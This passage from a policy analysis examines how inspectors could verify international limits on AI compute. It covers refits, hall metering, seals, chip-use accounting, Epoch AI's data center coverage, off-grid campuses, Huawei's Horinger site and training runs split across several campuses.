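A refit can change a campus's capacity even more. Epoch AI projects that the Shackelford County campus will have 3,623,000 H100e on 1,400 MW of IT power, or about 2,590 H100e per megawatt. If Oracle refitted Abilene with chips at that ratio, the campus would have:

*824 MW × 2,590 H100e per MW ≈ 2,130,000 H100e*

That is 2.1 times its current capacity with no change in IT power. After the refit, a tenth of the campus could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

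The exact increase would depend on when the refit took place. Epoch AI expects the first five Shackelford buildings to average about 2,200 H100e per megawatt and the last five nearly 3,000, because they will open later. At those ratios, a refitted Abilene would have 1.8 or 2.4 times its present computing capacity. The ratios are projections, since Shackelford has no working chips yet, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* gives a higher total for that campus, 4.2 million H100e.

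A refit on this scale would cost about $21 billion, based on the $26 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI's cost model allows for servers and networks. Records of chip sales might reveal a purchase that large, but Oracle could report it as part of its spending on all its sites. The work may also be fairly routine for the largest operators. SpaceX's filing describes "a repeatable playbook for reconfiguration and recommissioning" when new generations of chips arrive.

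### When the campus total is enough

Inspectors can ignore most reallocations if an agreement only caps total computing capacity, measured in H100e. That total doesn't depend on who rents the chips, what the chips are used for or which hall they are in. Inspectors would need to check for new chips, but they would have no reason to examine anyone's customers, code or models.

A cap on capacity also has an advantage over limits on training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training a model, but accept that agreements may later have to cover further training and inference. A capacity cap covers all three from the start because they all need chips, and a company can't get around it by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

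A cap in megawatts would be easier to check at the boundary, but refitting a campus with newer chips could double the computing possible under the same cap. Governments would have to lower the cap as chips improved or accept that computing capacity would keep growing.

The campus total is not enough if an agreement limits individual training runs, as thresholds in operations do, because it only gives the most computation a campus could have done. For Abilene, that is about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40% of peak, roughly 60 times California's threshold of 10²⁶. To guarantee from the total alone that no 90-day run at that utilization could exceed that threshold, an agreement would have to keep every campus below about 16,000 H100e, or 13 MW of IT power at Abilene's ratio.

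Even that might not work, because several campuses could share a training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and that well-resourced states might do this to avoid inspection. An agreement that limits training runs therefore needs a way to check what happens inside the campus.

### Tenant declarations

The least intrusive remedy is a tenant list. For each tenant, the operator would declare the number and type of chips, the halls they are in, the start date and the general purpose. Tenants would declare the same details, and inspectors would look for differences, much as Cape Fear Advisors did with the SpaceX and Anthropic filings. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the amount of material one plant ships with the amount another receives.

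The declarations would need frequent updates. The 13-month interval in the draft American grid rules would be too long, since a tenant with a 90-day contract could arrive and leave between two updates. An agreement could instead require notice within a few days of any change.

The main drawback is that the list would reveal who a company's customers are and how much spare capacity it has, though inspectors could keep it confidential. But a declared purpose does not limit what the chips can do. Anthropic said that Colossus 1 would improve service for Claude subscribers, but Anthropic also trains models on Nvidia chips. And if an operator misuses its own chips, no tenant's declaration could contradict the operator.

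### Meters in each hall

A meter on each of Abilene's 32 halls would show when a hall shut down for a refit or when load moved from one hall to another. The meters would also help inspectors check declarations. A run using a tenth of the campus would need about 82 MW of IT power, more than three halls use at full load, so inspectors could easily disprove a claim that the halls running it were idle.

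Hall meters are much less useful for detecting when a busy hall switches from inference to training. The total load might stay the same, and the operator could smooth out any change in its pattern over time. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify workloads by power use alone when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them record the power use of known workloads. That access would create a serious confidentiality problem, whereas metering alone reveals fairly little.

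Hourly totals for each hall would be enough to detect most refits and moves, and would reveal less about each tenant than detailed readings.

### Seals and cameras

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Cameras at the doors and loading bays could also record deliveries of new chips and the movement of chips between buildings.

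Sealing every rack would give closer control but would be hard to maintain. At 72 chips to a rack, Abilene's roughly 400,000 chips would fill about 5,600 racks. If 5% of the chips needed replacing each year, technicians would replace about 55 a day and would have to break seals every day to do it. It would be more practical to seal spare entrances and unused halls, and to record every chip that passes through the remaining doors.

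Cameras inside the halls could reveal server designs, staff routines and security weaknesses. Pointing them only at the exits and storing the footage on site would reduce that risk, though both governments would still have to examine the cameras for hidden transmitters. Neither seals nor cameras would detect a new workload on chips that stay where they are.

### Checks of building design

Nuclear inspectors check that a plant matches its declared design, and inspectors could do the same for a data hall. The declared design would show how much power and cooling each row of racks can use and how the chips connect. An inspector could then notice if an operator had prepared an ordinary hall for AI servers or added a fast link to the building next door.

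Design checks could also enforce limits on the kind of work a hall can do. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on interconnect bandwidth especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. That connection can carry the text users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access and would have to keep monitoring, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

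With chips like Abilene's, such a group would have about 330 H100e and could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 40% of peak, a fifth of the European threshold. A company would have to get around the limit on many groups at once to do a large pre-training run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to prevent because much of its computing goes into generating answers. Isolated groups could generate the answers and send them as ordinary text to another site, which would use them to update the model. The limit would also keep the operator from switching those halls to training when demand from users fell. The drawings would need protection, so inspectors might have to study them on site.

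### Inspections and records of chip use

Inspectors can find a refit by opening a random sample of racks. If a tenth of Abilene's racks held undeclared chips, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such rack. If only 1% did, inspectors would need to sample about 300 racks for a 95% chance. This works only if the operator doesn't know the sample in advance and can't move chips during the count.

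A count cannot show what the chips have been doing. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the data center keeps a register of each chip's activity and inspectors verify it. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. At 40% of peak, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

*10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 35 million H100e-hours*

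Abilene has about 2.2 billion H100e-hours over 90 days, so a run of 35 million would use only 1.6% of them. To rule out such a run, the register would have to account reliably for more than 98% of the campus's chip time. It would also have to cover idle chips, because otherwise an operator could hide a run on chips it falsely reported as idle.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, and some of their methods overlap with Scher and Thiergart's. The table combines both sets of proposals for checking the register.

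| Method | What inspectors could learn | Confidentiality and security costs |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensors and re-running part of the declared work | Whether declared jobs are genuine and add up to the expected total | Code and data must go to a separate computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Network taps between chips | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | Taps handle sensitive data; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
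| Secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared work | The processor can read the model, so its case must resist tampering |
| Security features inside the chip | A log of the chip's activity | Both sides must trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Staff may face retaliation or reveal unrelated secrets |
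| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages or hacking | Other countries can't easily verify it; the methods are hostile |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. But they say the technical layers can probably be circumvented until there is much more research, so no agreement should rely on any one of them yet. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation. They could be fairly effective against a secret refit, which would involve many technicians, but less so against a change of workload that only a few engineers knew about.

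Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic that physical access can substitute for technology that isn't ready. This is convincing for counting chips but less so for checking workloads, because an inspector standing beside a rack can't see whether it is training a model, and letting the inspector read the rack's memory could expose the model to theft.

### Separating AI from other computing

An agreement could also ban companies from mixing AI with other computing on one campus. Every server inside the boundary would then count toward the AI total, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide which halls to include. The ban would help with mixed sites such as Prometheus. Epoch AI's figures leave out the other computing at these sites because they count only the capacity of AI chips.

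The ban would require less access to secrets than inspections would, but it would interfere most with how companies build and run their sites. Owners of existing mixed campuses would have to move ordinary servers elsewhere or have them counted as AI. Cloud companies would also lose some of the savings from shared buildings and staff.

The ban would work best as a rule about hardware. SpaceXAI advertises Colossus 1 for scientific simulations as well as AI, and the same chips can do both. If the ban covered the work instead of the chips, inspectors would have to check every job, which the ban is supposed to avoid.

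A ban on mixing would still allow training and inference on the same campus, since both are AI. An agreement could also require separate sites for them and limit bandwidth at the inference sites. SpaceX then could not train Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while Anthropic served Claude's users there, and companies would need to build spare capacity for each purpose. Requiring separate sites would be hard to justify for a capacity cap, which doesn't depend on the distinction between training and inference. It might be justified for a limit on training runs if governments were unwilling to let inspectors check the work itself.

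## Finding what campus accounts leave out

Even a perfect set of campus accounts covers only the campuses on the inspectors' list. The nearest public equivalent to such a list is the database of AI data centers that Epoch AI launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By September 2026 it had 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held 44% of the world's AI compute. By December it had 99 sites, but the estimated share had risen only to 46%, partly because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

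### Comparing the list with chip sales

The calculation itself is simple:

*coverage = computing capacity at listed sites ÷ capacity of all AI chips deployed worldwide*

Nobody can count all the world's chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates the total from sales. For Nvidia, it divides the revenue from computing products among chip models, then uses their prices to work out how many Nvidia sold. For example, if one model brought in $30 billion at $30,000 per chip, Nvidia sold a million of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, though Epoch AI is least confident in the Amazon figures. *AI Chip Sales* leaves out smaller designers and doesn't subtract chips that their owners have retired.

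Most of the sales estimates have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two, and the estimates for individual sites also have errors. The resulting 90% interval for coverage runs from 30% to 79%, which is too wide to reveal a missing campus. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e, and a campus of Abilene's present size would have been about 5% of that.

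### Unlisted is not the same as hidden

On Epoch AI's central estimate, 54% of the world's AI compute is missing from its list. Most of that is probably not secret.

Epoch AI leaves some sites off its list by choice. It mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and it prioritizes the largest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they still do, they own at least 25 of the 54 percentage points of compute missing from the list, even if they also own every chip on it.

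Delays between sale and use can make a list look less complete than it is. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a three-month lag. A list that included 8 million H100e would cover 40% of the total sold but 50% of the total running. The same article estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, so others used at least three quarters of the running total.

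### Small sites and the choice of threshold

An agreement has to set a minimum size for the sites it covers. A lower threshold includes more compute but gives inspectors more sites to watch. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, a few of them projections, for the 40 listed sites that were operating in mid-June 2026. It converts computing capacity to power using the ratio at Abilene.

| Smallest site included | Approximate IT power | Sites | Share of listed compute | Average share added per extra site |
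|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 400 MW | 5 | 40% | 8.0% |
| 200,000 H100e | 160 MW | 14 | 69% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 H100e | 80 MW | 26 | 89% | 1.7% |
| 50,000 H100e | 40 MW | 35 | 97% | 0.9% |
| No minimum | – | 40 | 100% | 0.5% |

The table understates how much compute a high threshold leaves out, because Epoch AI looks for large sites first. A threshold of 100,000 H100e would exclude 14 of the listed sites, which hold only 11% of the table's compute. But Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. About 16 sites with 50 MW of IT power each would match Abilene, and Epoch AI's separate database of GPU clusters has over 500 entries.

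The shares also apply only to listed compute. If the June pattern still held in December, listed sites with at least 200,000 H100e would have had 69% of 46%, or about 32% of the world total.

More sites also pass a fixed threshold every year. In mid-June 2025, Colossus 1 was the only site in the dataset with 200,000 H100e. Two Amazon sites reached that level a week later, and by the following June there were 14 such sites.

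The right threshold depends on what the agreement limits. Under a cap on total capacity, inspectors could accept rough estimates for small sites, since errors there would barely change the total. Under a limit on training runs, a threshold of 100,000 H100e would be much too high, because about 16,000 H100e could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. One compromise is to require full accounts, with meters and inspections, from sites above 100,000 H100e, and a short declaration of chips and users from every smaller site with more than a few thousand chips.

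### AI chips in ordinary cloud buildings

Lowering the threshold doesn't help if inspectors can't tell that a building contains AI chips. Cloud companies can install them in halls that also hold ordinary servers, and Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above. A campus account based on AI sites would leave out such a building even if the company hadn't tried to hide it.

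A campus's users are harder to identify than its buildings. In early November, Epoch AI had recorded a chip owner for 90% of its 96 sites but a user for only 74%, and it had marked some of those entries as likely or speculative. A developer that rents small amounts of capacity in many cloud regions may not appear in the account of any one campus.

### Campuses with no grid connection

In Texas, on-site gas generation is quickly becoming an alternative to the grid connection for powering data centers. By November 20, 2026, data centers there had permits for about 26 GW of it, according to Thomas. That is more than the combined 20.4 GW of facility power at all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list.

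Most of these plants don't exist yet. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, counted about 3 GW operating or under construction. Some of the campuses will also use the grid, as Abilene does, so the 26 GW doesn't measure off-grid computing.

Other projects will have no grid connection. The developer Nexus is building a campus for Anthropic south of Dallas and has told regulators that its gas plant won't be "physically interconnected with any utility". Pacifico Energy has a permit for up to 7.65 GW at GW Ranch in West Texas, which The Energy Mag's *Texas Approves 7.65 GW Air Permit for Pacifico Energy’s AI Power Campus* (2026) describes as a private-grid site for AI data centers. Nationwide, companies plan to build gas plants for nearly 60 data centers to avoid connecting them to the grid, The Texas Tribune reports, citing Cleanview.

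Cleanview counted the Texas plants from air permits, which can reveal sites missing from utility records but can also be late or incomplete. At SpaceX's new campus near Brownsville, satellite images showed the company installing temporary turbines before it had a permit. Nexus has a permit for only about 490 MW of the 1.6 GW planned for its campus.

### What outsiders learned about Huawei's Horinger campus

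Outsiders have fewer documents about data centers in China, and enclosed substations make it harder to check a site's power supply. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) nevertheless gives a detailed estimate for one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

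The images also showed which buildings were running. In one, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each color. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation.

For the fourth building, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used a local government notice that a "completion acceptance filing" was made around September 23. Allowing three months to install the servers gives a starting date of December 22. Epoch AI also multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area. This lowers the total for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW was already operating. An inspector who relied only on cooling equipment would have overestimated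 the total by about a third.

Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming each chip went into service four months after its sale. They estimated that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total. That total was 7% of their figure for Colossus 2 and is about 5.5% of Epoch AI's higher December figure.

The chip estimate is much less certain than the evidence that the buildings are running. Its 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The central estimate implies about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2.

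Horinger was also a known site, and finding unknown ones is harder. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search is useful evidence about the hubs but weaker evidence about the rest of the country. Press reports can give an early lead. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a new Inner Mongolia data center. At the performance Epoch AI assumes for the same chip at Horinger, 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger has now.

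### One training run on several campuses

Inspectors could find every campus, account for each one correctly and still miss a large training run that several campuses share. Companies have said that they train this way. Google wrote in its 2023 technical report on Gemini that it had trained the largest model on chips in several data centers. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so that it could run the same job across both.

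The two Fairwater sites are more than 1,000 km apart, and Epoch AI lists them separately. Together they have about 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene.

In the simplest arrangement, each campus has a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the campuses combine the changes they have calculated. The connection between them has to carry roughly:

*data rate = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time per step*

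Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. For a model with one trillion 16-bit parameters and ten-second steps, the rate is 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. A single pair of modern optical fibers can carry more than that. Distance adds a delay of about five milliseconds per 1,000 km, which hardly matters in a ten-second step. The chips within one campus exchange data much more often, so operators keep most of that traffic local.

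Linking sites can still be difficult in practice, as SpaceX reportedly found with Colossus 1. Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps before combining results. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though only on small language models. The same reduction would lower the average rate in the example above to about 3 gigabits per second. A register of very fast links might therefore omit some connections that matter.

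Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a larger network in China that joins computing centers in 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Efficiency depends heavily on the kind of work, so this figure doesn't show that developers could train a leading model across all 40 cities.

Suppose a developer splits a run between two campuses, using 10,000 H100e at each for 90 days at 40% of peak. Each campus contributes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it. Even if both campuses report their electricity, chips and tenants accurately, neither account will show a run above the threshold. If the campuses are in different countries, both governments may lack the information to add the two parts together.

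The remedy is a second account for each developer, with an entry for every large run that lists all the sites involved. Each campus would report the chip-hours it used on that run, and inspectors would add them up. Epoch AI already publishes rough estimates of total compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, using power disclosures, financial filings and its own site analysis. But those totals combine research, training and inference, so inspectors can't use them to identify individual runs.

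### Records that could fill the gaps

| Gap | Most useful additional record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small sites | Chip sales by buyer and delivery address | Resales and later moves |
| Ordinary cloud buildings | The cloud company's hardware inventory, checked against sales | Which customers use the chips |
| Campuses off the grid | Air permits and gas deliveries | How much of the power goes to computing |
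| Countries with few public records | Customs declarations | Chips made in the country |
| Unknown users | Cloud contracts and identity checks | What the customers run |
| Runs on several campuses | Declarations by run, checked against each site's chip-hours | Runs that nobody declares |

Chip sales are the best place to start because a few companies design most AI chips. Public estimates give totals by designer and, less reliably, by owner. An agreement would need the sellers' records, with serial numbers and delivery addresses, so that inspectors could match each shipment to a campus account. Inspectors could then question the buyer of any chips that matched no account, which they could not do using Epoch AI's 54% figure.

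Customs declarations can confirm what crossed a border, when, and who imported it. But the tariff codes that countries share group AI servers with other computers, so inspectors would also need invoices with model numbers. Customs data would reveal little about Horinger because Huawei is a Chinese supplier. Smuggled chips don't appear in the data at all.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shows how analysts combine partial records. One author added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100e. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but the second author already knew the first result and said the demand estimate relied much more on guesswork.

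That total includes machines outside China, which a campus account would assign to the country where they are located. Only cloud contracts can connect those machines to the Chinese customers renting them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese customers rent, if they track it. ChinaTalk argues for "Know Your Customer" rules, similar to banks' identity checks. Such rules would help inspectors group a developer's rented chips across many sites if cloud companies also identified who ultimately controlled each customer.
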